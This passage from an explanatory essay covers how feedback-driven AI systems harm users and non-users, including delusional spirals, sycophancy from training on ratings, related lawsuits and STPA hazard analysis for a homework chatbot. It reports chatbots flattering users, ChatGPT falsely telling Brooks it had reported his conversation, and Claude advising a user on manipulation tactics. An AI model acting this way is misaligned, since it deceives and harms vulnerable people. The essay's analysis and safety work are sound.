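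Researchers have since obtained people's own accounts and records. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had also begun by using the chatbot for practical work, then gradually moved to emotional support, role play or intense collaboration on grand theories. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority.

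A larger study examined the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers classified the 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person, using 28 kinds of behaviour, such as the chatbot attributing great significance to the user. Moore, one of the researchers, told Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" such spirals.

That caution is appropriate, since these studies all selected people because something had gone wrong and so cannot show how often similar conversations end harmlessly. Psychosis could also cause heavy chatbot use, since someone entering an episode may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. McGill University points out that people with psychosis have also found personal messages in films and novels. But chatbots could still make an existing illness worse because, unlike films and novels, they can answer a person's questions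 and agree with their interpretation.

Nobody has a good estimate of how common these episodes are. The Human Line Project, which collects reports of them, had documented nearly 300 by early 2026, according to CyberPeace. This count includes only known cases, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so an effect on even one user in 10,000 would involve 80,000 people.

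Companies have the data to produce better estimates, but Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that they are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. Independent researchers could follow heavy users and similar people who rarely use chatbots and compare how many in each group develop delusions. They would need information about people's mental health before they began using chatbots, because mental illness may cause the heavy use.

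### Why satisfaction is not enough

Researchers can check beliefs against the facts. For example, whether Brooks had made a mathematical discovery did not depend on how he felt about ChatGPT. Preferences are harder to judge because there may be no fact that makes a taste correct.

Suppose a woman can choose between a feed of quiet local news and a feed of angry political argument. She rates each out of ten before using either, then rates both again after using the angry feed for several months.

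| When she rates the feeds | Quiet feed | Angry feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before using either | 7 | 4 |
| After months with the angry feed | 3 | 8 |

The quiet feed is better by her original preferences and the angry feed by her new ones, and she is now more satisfied than she had expected to be with either. Her satisfaction doesn't show whether the feed served her well, because the feed created the preferences she is using to judge it.

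Engagement-based ranking implicitly treats people's choices as the standard for a good feed. This respects their freedom and provides plenty of data, but a feed full of angry posts meets that standard once it has given people a taste for anger. Asking people what they value helps when their impulses and judgement differ, as they did for political tweets in the Twitter audit. But if the feed has changed their judgement too, their survey answers will change along with their clicks.

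A developer could instead judge a system by the preferences people had before they used it. The angry feed would fail that standard, but so would a music service that taught someone to love opera or a conversation that talked someone out of a prejudice, because the standard treats every change as a loss.

It may be fairer to ask how someone's preferences would have developed without the system. Experiments can estimate this for groups, as Gauthier and colleagues did by assigning people to different feeds. But the alternative is not neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and a person who leaves social media may watch partisan television instead. It is not obvious why preferences formed in those conditions should count for more.

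Another possible standard is whether people approve of the change later, after a break from the system and once they know how it influenced them. Brooks condemned his conversations with ChatGPT after he broke away from them. But this standard can't be applied to people who never take a break, and someone whose values have changed completely may approve of the result. In the study of Claude conversations, users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

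Some standards concern how a system changes people, not what they end up wanting. They allow influence that works through accurate information and in ways people would accept if they understood them. ChatGPT's false claim that it had reported Brooks's conversation would fail such a standard no matter how satisfied he was. The standard is less helpful for ranking feeds, because every feed has to put something first and no order persuades people by giving reasons. Disclosure alone is also a weak safeguard, since sycophantic advice affected people who knew it came from an AI.

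Finally, a developer can judge a system by outcomes that do not depend on users' approval, such as their sleep and friendships or how hostile public debate becomes. Milli and colleagues tried a version of this. They ranked tweets by people's stated preferences and broke ties in favour of tweets that were not hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the company has to choose the outcomes and decide how much each matters, which gives it considerable power over what millions of people read. It also has to measure them well. Facebook's stated aim in 2018 was to improve people's well-being, but it judged success largely by counting their comments and reshares.

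## Who bears the harm, and who is responsible?

The people a feedback loop harms are often missing from the system's data. Some stop using the system because it works badly for them, and others keep using it but never rate it. Many are not users at all, such as people in a neighbourhood that is heavily patrolled because of forecasting software, or patients monitored by a hospital alarm.

Chatbots also affect people outside the conversation. In one pattern that Sharma and colleagues found, Claude wrote a user's romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and advised the user on manipulation tactics and how long to wait before sending each message. Only the user, not the person receiving the messages, could give these answers a thumbs-up.

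### How minimising average error drives people away

Developers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible. A large group of users affects that average more than a small one, so the model tends to fit the large group better. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, examined what happens when the people it serves badly leave and the developer retrains on data from those who remain. In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes each round as

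λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in group k in round t, and Rₖ is the group's average error. The fraction who stay, ν(Rₖ), falls as the error rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

In one of their examples, two groups want different things from a single setting. Suppose a voice assistant speaks to everyone at the same speed. Half of its users want it one step slower than normal (−1) and half want it one step faster (+1). A user's error is the squared distance between the speed they want and the speed they get. The setting with the lowest average error is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1. If the fraction of users who stay each round is e^(−error), 37% of each group stays, and equal numbers of newcomers join each group, so the groups remain equal in size.

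Now suppose chance raises the faster group's share to 51%. Retraining moves the speed to 0.02, so the error is 0.96 for the faster group and 1.04 for the slower one. About 38.3% of the faster group and 35.3% of the slower group stay, which raises the faster group's share to 51.1%. The imbalance grows by about 10% a round at first. Eventually the speed approaches +1, where the slower group's error is 4 and fewer than 2% of its members stay each round.

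This outcome depends on how people react to errors. If the fraction of users who stay were e^(−2 × error), only 14% would stay at an error of 1, and most users in any round would be newcomers. Because newcomers arrive in equal numbers, the imbalance would shrink by about a third each round.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier serving two groups, each starting with 1,000 users. A single rule could serve both groups well, but random differences in accuracy slowly shrank one group. In most runs, accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A system can therefore pass a fairness test at launch and become unfair later.

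### Giving large errors more weight

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current mix. In practice, it ignores every error below a threshold η and squares the excess of the rest, minimising the average of

(error − η)², for errors above η.

With a threshold of 1, an error of 3 counts as 4 and an error of 1.1 counts as 0.01. The larger error has 400 times the weight of the smaller one, compared with less than three times in an ordinary average. The developer only needs to know how small a group the method should protect, not who belongs to which group.

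In the classifier simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that would otherwise have shrunk. Hashimoto and colleagues then tried it on text autocomplete, training models on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They assigned Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to copy tweets in one dialect or the other with the software's help, collected 1,000 responses, and used them to simulate later rounds.

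Among workers copying African-American English, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly among workers copying the other dialect. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying, and those who said they would keep using the software might not actually do so.

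Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions, because the cases with large errors may not belong to the groups that suffer discrimination. The method also cannot easily distinguish a badly served minority from people submitting false data, so it could amplify the dishonest votes described earlier. It cannot give extra weight to people who have already left, because the data no longer includes the model's errors on them.

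### Who rates chatbots?

Most people who keep using an AI system never rate its output. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, by 372 people, who voted on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public AI reviewing tool, who were probably researchers, voted on 2.5% of 27,587 comments.

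The way a developer collects feedback can also affect how satisfied users appear to be. The reviewing tool received 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes. But in two collections of real chatbot conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that people's follow-up messages often contained negative feedback and seldom contained positive feedback. The products differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a developer who counts only votes could get a more favorable impression than one who reads the messages.

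Users of the reviewing tool marked 24% of the comments they had upvoted as "resolved", and 41% of those they had downvoted, apparently because some used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. A developer who took "resolved" as a sign of approval and rewarded it would have rewarded some comments that users had downvoted.

None of these counts shows who the voters were, and direct evidence on their age, language or income is scarce. Research on feedback can have the same gap. *Feedback by Design* (2026), for example, interviewed 16 volunteers about what stops people from giving chatbots useful feedback, and 11 of them were experienced users from large technology companies and academic institutions.

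There is better evidence that the choice of raters matters. Frik and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Kirk and colleagues in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. Different groups ranked the models differently, and the average scores hid the preferences of minorities.

Small differences in voting rates can make such a bias worse. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in English and 100 use it equally often in Somali. If the English speakers vote on 2% of answers and the Somali speakers on 0.5%, English votes will outnumber Somali votes by 40 to 1, even though there are only 10 times as many English speakers.

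### Feedback forms that more people can use

Frik and colleagues found 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight of them had no way to give feedback. Some of the others accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone, which excludes anyone who has only a phone. Some hid their feedback buttons until the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it.

Forms were particularly poor at collecting reports of serious harm. When Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay users to report a problem with an AI feature, some of those with harmful or technical problems did not use the thumbs-down button because they thought it was only for voting. Many forms had no option for bias or offensive content, or put it where it was hard to find. Participants also took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and did not think of harassment.

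The study's main recommendations are:

- Put clearly visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, with a label inviting feedback.
- Provide a separate "Report a problem" link for people who think a thumbs-down isn't serious enough.
- Let users choose from a short list of common problems, including "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful", and add details in their own words.
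- Offer the same form on phones and the web, and explain how the company will use the answers.

These changes are sensible, but the 13 participants were all existing eBay users who were fluent in English, and the youngest was 36. Better forms also reach only people who still use the product. Developers who want to know why people left have to contact them, and developers whose systems affect non-users also need to give those people a way to report harm.

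### Do users know what their reactions are for?

A thumbs-down can at once be a complaint, a training example and a measurement in an experiment. Most of the products Frik and colleagues inspected didn't explain what would happen to the vote. Users could not tell whether their feedback would change the model for everyone or only adjust their own recommendations, or whether the company would receive the whole conversation. When a form included a privacy notice, it usually appeared after the user had clicked a thumb, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote by then. "Learn more" links generally led to policies for the whole product, which rarely covered feedback.

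Such a policy may give a company legal permission, but a user who has never seen it has not made an informed choice. The eBay participants found a clear privacy notice easy to understand, but some said they probably wouldn't read it in ordinary use. A few words beside the button would probably inform more people than a better-written policy.

Trials also raise the question of consent. Frik and colleagues obtained their participants' consent, paid them $50 each and submitted the study to an ethics committee, which ruled it exempt from oversight. In 2025 OpenAI promised to consider an opt-in trial, which suggests that people in its ordinary A/B tests had not opted in. Asking for consent every time a company changes a button would be excessive, but it is more reasonable when the new version could affect someone's mental health or when the company already has doubts about it.

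Consent is also a limited safeguard. People who agree to let their votes train a model cannot consent for the other users whose answers will change. If users know exactly how their votes affect training, some may vote strategically, as the participants in Kenya did when they could see the rule that classified them.

Some of these questions are now before the courts. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies read conversations without users' consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes another, filed on 13 October 2026 on behalf of a mother and her two children, over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

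### Why organisations miss the harm

Satisfaction and growth figures can both improve while a product drives people away. Suppose 900 users rate a product 4.5 out of 5 and 100 badly served users rate it 2, for an average of 4.25. The 100 leave, and 150 people who resemble the satisfied majority join. The average rises to 4.5 and the number of users to 1,050. A manager with targets for satisfaction and growth would have met both and would have no reason to ask about the 100 who left.

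Pressure to release quickly adds to the problem. A tester who delays a launch causes an obvious setback but cannot point to the harm that the delay prevented, so a vague concern is easy to overrule, as happened with GPT-4o. Bernard and Hendrix report unproven allegations by eight US states that OpenAI has moved from one release to the next with too little safety testing and has failed to keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

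The knowledge needed to spot a harmful loop may also be split between organisations. The reviewing tool in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The tool's operators collected votes on its comments and learned that 71% of the downvoted ones were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable demands for detail. They could rewrite their instructions to Claude, but only Anthropic could retrain it. Similarly, when a hospital buys a risk model, detecting a loop can require both the staff's knowledge of which patients they treated and the supplier's knowledge of how it trained the model.

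### Who should answer for it?

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. A common legal test asks whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. In the earlier GPT-4o example, flattery earned the higher reward only because of three changes together, so each change passes the test. If a fourth team had made a similar change, flattery would still have earned the higher reward with any one of the four removed. Each team could then truthfully say that its change made no difference.

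The developer arguably has the most control, because it chooses the reward signals and can compare conversations across millions of users. Developers argue that they can't foresee what each person will do. In a federal case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is stronger for a single crime than for a pattern of harm, because a company can measure how often its model agrees with delusional claims even if it can't predict which user will develop a delusion.

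**The deployer**, the organisation that uses the system, decides who will be subject to it and can usually switch it off. A deployer such as a hospital or police force also sees consequences that the developer never hears about. But the deployer may be unable to inspect the training data or correct the model, and a small organisation may not have the staff to look for a feedback loop.

**Users** are responsible for some choices, such as forging a signature after a chatbot approves of the idea. They are much harder to blame for what the model learned, since one honest vote has little effect and most voters don't know how the company will use it. The case for holding them responsible is also weaker when the product affects their judgement, and weaker still when they are children.

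These positions differ mainly over whether responsibility should fall on whoever made the last decision before the harm or on whoever was able to prevent it. The second approach suits feedback loops better. Whoever approves the combined update should answer for its combined effect, and whoever holds the outcome data should have to check it and pass on warnings. Responsibility has to include a duty to look for harm, or a company could protect itself by measuring nothing. A serious objection is that the records a company keeps to find harm can become evidence against it, so heavier liability might discourage record-keeping unless the law also requires it.

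It can also be unclear whether investors and suppliers are responsible. In a lawsuit over the companion app Character.AI, Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing services to it was not aiding wrongdoing. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court records published by an app maker, reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google, but the case settled before a trial could test the argument.

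### Where the lawsuits stand

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida, 2024) | Defects in the app caused a 14-year-old's death | Most claims survived in May 2025; the parties settled and the case ended in October 2026 |
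| Three other family suits against Character.AI | Chatbots harmed children | The parties settled and the cases ended in October 2026 |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California) | ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts | A court coordinated 12 cases in February 2026 |
| Suits by Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about safety | No ruling by 25 October 2026 |

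The most informative ruling so far is in *Garcia*, where the judge held that the app counted as a product insofar as the claims concerned design defects, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But she was deciding only whether the case could continue, not whether the allegations were true. The settlement's terms are not in the court record, and the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again.

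Harm from a feedback loop can take years to appear, and by then the company responsible may no longer exist in the same form. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company is seeking to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, under procedures a court approved on 4 November.

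The California cases bear most directly on user feedback because they concern GPT-4o, the model that received the sycophantic update, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs in suits against OpenAI. The court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a suit by Allan Brooks, whose conversations with ChatGPT are described above. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports.

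Plaintiffs who claim that training on feedback caused an injury would have to show that the training made the model more flattering and that the flattery harmed a particular person. The developer's internal comparisons of model versions could help show the first, and plaintiffs might obtain them if a lawsuit reaches the evidence-gathering stage.

Eight states took a different route on 14 October 2026, filing separate suits that focus on OpenAI's claims about safety and cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. Texas also sued under consumer protection law that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Such cases may depend less on proving how the model affected one person than on what the company knew and what it told the public. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has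 built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

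## How can a team map harmful loops before release?

A team can look for harmful feedback loops before release by mapping who controls what in and around the system, and what feedback each controller gets afterwards. This is a kind of hazard analysis, which engineers have used since the 1940s. The older methods suit machinery better than feedback loops because they divide a system into components, consider how each could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the components don't affect one another through feedback loops.

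They give an example from car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Every component worked as designed, but the ferry crossing moved the cars with their engines off and triggered the device. Nobody could drive the rental cars off at the other end, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks arrived.

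People who manage machine-learning models can have a similar blind spot. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) interviewed people who build and run such models in the financial industry. The interviewees' usual procedures covered data, software and technical performance, but left out much of the social setting in which the model operated. Such procedures would probably miss a loop that runs through a nurse's phone calls or a lender's reputation in one district.

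System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, includes people and organisations in the analysis. It has four steps: name the losses, draw who controls what, list the ways each control action could be unsafe, and describe the scenarios that would produce those unsafe actions.

### Step 1: Name the losses and hazards

Suppose a company offers schools a chatbot that helps pupils aged 11 to 16 with their homework. Pupils rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Every Sunday, software called a retraining pipeline trains the model on the week's ratings and releases the new version if it passes automated tests. Teachers can switch the chatbot to a mode that gives only hints, and parents get a weekly email about their child's use.

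A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. It can go well beyond injury. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness and reputation. The company should therefore ask pupils, parents and teachers what they have to lose, as well as its own managers. They might agree on three losses:

- **L1:** Pupils fail to learn what the homework was meant to teach.
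- **L2:** Some groups of pupils get a worse education than others.
- **L3:** A pupil comes to serious harm.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. It has to be something the company can influence. The company can't prevent a pupil from having a terrible week at home, but it can decide what the chatbot does when the pupil mentions it. The hazards might be:

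- **H1:** The chatbot does work that pupils need to do themselves (L1).
- **H2:** The chatbot tells pupils that their wrong answers are right (L1).
- **H3:** The chatbot's help gets worse for one group of pupils (L1, L2).
- **H4:** The chatbot takes the place of an adult when a pupil is in distress (L3).

Beginners often list causes instead of hazards. For example, "Retraining gives too much weight to thumbs-up clicks" is a possible cause of H2. A team that wrote it down as the hazard could overlook other causes, such as an error in the material the chatbot draws on.

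Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint. For H2, the chatbot must not tell pupils that wrong answers are right, and if it does, the company must detect this and correct the pupils' misunderstanding. Teams can easily forget the second requirement, but fixing the chatbot won't help a pupil who has already learned the wrong rule and moved on.

### Step 2: Draw who controls what

A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal. Analysts draw the controllers with the greatest authority at the top. Arrows pointing down show the controllers' control actions, and arrows pointing up show the feedback they receive. Analysts can also put this information in a table.

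| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Chooses the reward signal; can block or withdraw a version | Average ratings, weekly use, automated test results |
| Retraining pipeline | Trains and releases new versions | Pupils' ratings, automated test results |
| Chatbot | Gives pupils answers or hints | Pupils' messages |
| Teachers | Set homework; turn on hints-only mode | Finished homework, marks in class tests |
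| Parents | Limit when and how long a child uses the chatbot | Weekly email with hours of use and the child's average rating |

Pupils influence the model by giving feedback through their ratings, but they don't control it in this sense, because they aren't responsible for how it turns out.

Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the structure can expose flaws. Here, teachers know from class tests whether pupils are learning but can't change the model, and the product team that can change it never sees the marks.

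The table also contains two feedback loops. The obvious one goes from ratings to retraining to new answers and back to ratings. The other goes through the teachers, who may conclude that the class is ready for harder work if the chatbot improves everyone's homework. Pupils who can't do the harder work then rely on the chatbot even more, and their homework still looks good. A team can use the five kinds of loop found in lending as a checklist to look for other loops.

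### Step 3: List the unsafe control actions

Analysts check every control action for the four ways it can be unsafe. These are some of the results for the homework chatbot.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The product team does not block a new version that confirms more of pupils' mistakes | H2 |
| Not taken when needed | Parents do not step in when a distressed child confides only in the chatbot | H4 |
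| Taken when it creates a hazard | The pipeline rewards an answer that did a pupil's set homework | H1 |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pipeline releases a new version before teachers have tested what pupils learned with the last one | H1, H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pipeline keeps training on current users' ratings after most pupils who are new to English have left | H3 |

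Each entry lists the controller, the action, how the action is unsafe, the context and the hazard. The context matters because most of these actions are harmless at other times. For example, rewarding a full solution is reasonable if the pupil has finished an exercise and wants to check it.

The context also has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it. The team records mistaken beliefs in the next step, as causes.

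### Step 4: Write the scenarios and choose safeguards

Analysts next work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received a bad instruction or acted on a false picture of what it controls. Leveson and Thomas describe how an aircraft's automatic brakes could fail to engage on landing. While the system is correcting a skid, the wheel-speed signal can briefly read zero, and the brake controller may wrongly register that the aircraft has stopped. Pupils' ratings can cause a similar error in the retraining pipeline.

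In the pipeline that rewards the chatbot for doing set homework, a pupil with algebra problems due the next day gives a full solution a thumbs-up and a hint a thumbs-down. Suppose that across all schools, 80% of full solutions get a thumbs-up, compared with 60% of hints. Retraining makes full solutions more common, so pupils get less practice and find hints harder to use. If approval of hints then falls to 50%, the gap grows from 20 points to 30, and the next update pushes the model further towards full solutions.

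The safeguard is to stop using ratings of set homework as a reward. The company could instead give pupils a similar problem a few days later, without help, and reward the kind of chatbot answer that led pupils to solve it. But this creates a new loop, because the chatbot could learn to coach pupils for the follow-up problem. The company would have to analyse that loop too. It might ask teachers to write some of the problems and keep those out of training.

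The product team fails to block a bad version for a different reason. Pupils who don't know they are wrong are pleased to hear that they are right, so the average rating rises. The automated tests miss the fault because they contain only textbook questions and no mistaken attempts by pupils. The company could test every new version on a fixed set of pupils' real mistakes and compare it with the version from the start of the school year. If the new version confirms more of the mistakes, a named person should have the authority to block it, however good the ratings are.

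The timing is a problem because teachers test each topic after three weeks, and by then pupils have used three versions. If marks fall, nobody can tell which version caused it, and the company has already trained on all the ratings. Releasing one version per topic would slow improvements, but the marks would arrive before the next update.

The loop harms pupils who are new to English because those who leave stop giving ratings. The company could track use by school and language, contact pupils who stop using the system, and pause retraining if one group's use falls sharply.

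Parents might not step in, because the weekly email shows ten hours of use and a high rating, which looks like success. Including late-night use in the email would help. Because a pupil's distress may come from trouble at home, the safeguard for it shouldn't depend on parents. The chatbot could instead alert a trained member of the school's staff. Pupils who know about the alerts might confide in the chatbot less, so the school would also have to tell them where else they can get help.

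Analysts also look for correct actions that have no effect. For example, a teacher may turn on hints-only mode, but pupils may log in with personal accounts that the setting doesn't cover. Their thumbs-up clicks for full solutions would still train the model that the whole class uses. The company could exclude those ratings from training.

STPA is a worst-case analysis that doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the team has to decide which scenarios to address first. The team also has to decide when a safeguard should take effect. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes measurable limits that trigger a review or rollback when a system exceeds them.

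### Trials of STPA on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined how well STPA suits AI by applying it to three systems: a Dutch early-warning model for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generation for storyboard artists. They divided each system into three parts, such as data collection, model development and everyday use, and drew a control diagram for each.

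The four steps needed few changes. The main one was a broader view of losses. Rismani and colleagues included losses of privacy, creativity and a doctor's credibility in their cases, as well as threats to life. They recommend using existing lists of harms, such as the one by Shelby and colleagues, to identify losses.

Some unsafe actions were malfunctions, while others came from poor design choices, misuse or bad communication. In the sepsis case, the data team might include variables that reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. The model could then score well in tests by repeating that suspicion. A common cause across the three cases was a missing feedback channel between teams. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no way to report problems back to that group.

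The diagrams also had to reflect how people would use each system. For example, the sepsis alarm constrains doctors' decisions if a hospital requires them to act on it, but only informs them if they may ignore it.

Rismani and colleagues wrote a guideline called PHASE, based on their experience, for people without training in system safety. They argue that it helps analysts find hazards that arise from interactions between components, consider social causes, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes. But the lead author did the analyses, and only four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline. The study shows that a researcher can apply STPA to AI, but it doesn't show that a product team would find hazards it would otherwise have missed.

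Newer work leaves that question open. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applied STPA at a clinic whose radiotherapy system adjusts treatment in real time. Outside analysts did most of the work, which reduced the load on the clinic's staff but may have left gaps in the analysis. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to analyse an imaginary AI developer.

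Writing scenarios seems to be the hardest step to learn. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives a more structured procedure, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck.

### Three other ways to map a loop

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, concentrate on the screen between a person and an AI system. Their model, DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems), borrows from the theory behind thermostats. The AI takes the place of the thermostat and the user takes the place of the room. The interface is both the heater and the temperature sensor, because it presents the AI's output and records the user's reaction. The next output is

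O(t+1) = f(O(t), α × I(t)),

where O(t) is the current output, I(t) is the reaction that the interface recorded, and α is how strongly that reaction affects the next output. What the interface records may differ from what the user thought.

A DECAI analysis has five stages. Analysts describe the users' circumstances, identify what each design feature encourages or discourages, predict the effect on users, consider how that effect changes with repeated use, and check how often the system updates. In one example, a video app hides its "not interested" button behind a long press or another menu. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that most young users will not find it, so when they watch a harmful video they dislike, the app will count their viewing time as interest and recommend more like it. This hypothesis still needs to be tested.

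*Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023) presents a framework for tracing how decisions change the people a model will assess later. It has five elements: the model, the person or rule that acts on its prediction, the state of the world s, a transition function T and a projection function P. A decision d changes the world to a new state, s′ = T(s, d), but the model receives only P(s′), the part of that state its data covers.

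Their example is NarxCare, software that scores US patients from 000 to 999 for their risk of an opioid overdose. Suppose a doctor undertreats a patient in severe pain. The patient tries other doctors, the extra visits raise the score, and the next doctor refuses treatment. The patient's pain is part of s′ but not of P(s′), so an undertreated patient can look like someone who is misusing the drug.

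Biswas and colleagues recommend simulating harmful feedback loops and mention System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a starting point for setting safety requirements. They did not test the framework, and its results would depend on the transition function, which a team has to estimate before release.

In a Reward Report, developers record what a system optimises and update the record when that changes. The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) covers the system's owner, the dates the reward will be in use, a contact for feedback, and the goal. Developers must also explain what they gain by having the system learn from feedback instead of using a static model or hand-written rules.

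*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents reward reports as a complement to model cards, which document trained models, and datasheets, which document datasets. Developers would write a report before deployment so that regulators and the people affected could discuss the system's goal while it is still easy to change.

The justification may be the most useful part for the homework company, because school algebra doesn't change from week to week. If the company updated the model once a year, after checking pupils' exam results, there would be no weekly loop to control.

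| Approach | What it makes visible | What it might reveal about the homework chatbot | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECAI | How the interface shapes people's behaviour and the record of it | Pupils can approve an answer with one tap but need four to report a mistake | Anyone beyond one user and one AI system, such as teachers |
| Biswas and colleagues' framework | How decisions change people, and which changes the model can detect | Ratings show whether pupils liked an answer, not what they understood | A way to find out how people will actually respond |
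| Reward Reports | What the system optimises, who is responsible and why it learns from feedback | Nobody has explained why the model needs weekly retraining | Independent evidence that the stated goal matches what happens in use |

### Do independent teams find the same hazards?

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two older methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA) examines how each step of a process could fail, while the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT) is a form of guided brainstorming. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, each used one of the methods, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service.

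The HFMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61, but fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. With only one workshop, the service would have missed or only partly identified at least 31 risks. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

The groups differed in members, time and methods, so any of these could explain the gap. But Potts and colleagues also describe a test by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied the same method to the same process. The groups mapped the process similarly, yet few risks appeared on both lists, and the groups disagreed about how severe those were.

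STPA has the same weakness. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They think such methods make analysts' judgements easier to check but don't remove the need for judgement. When analysts have repeated an STPA, their results have been only weakly to moderately consistent with their own earlier ones.

Combining several people's analyses helps. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly with a related method, but their pooled results were significantly more valid. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been credible risks. The homework company could ask teachers and engineers to list hazards separately and then compare their lists. It may be especially valuable to find hazards that only the teachers identify,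 such as pupils using personal accounts to get around hints-only mode.

### Does hazard analysis prevent harm?

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. In some cases, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and other comparisons have had more mixed results.

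*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several studies that compare System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with other hazard analysis methods. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards best. In a study of mobile robots, the researchers preferred STPA to an older method but still recommended using both. A study of automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods it compared.

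These studies evaluate methods by the hazards they identify, and none shows that fewer people were harmed afterwards. Potts and colleagues explain that this would be hard to show because an organisation that analyses its hazards usually makes other changes too, and nobody has a complete list of the true risks to compare with the results.

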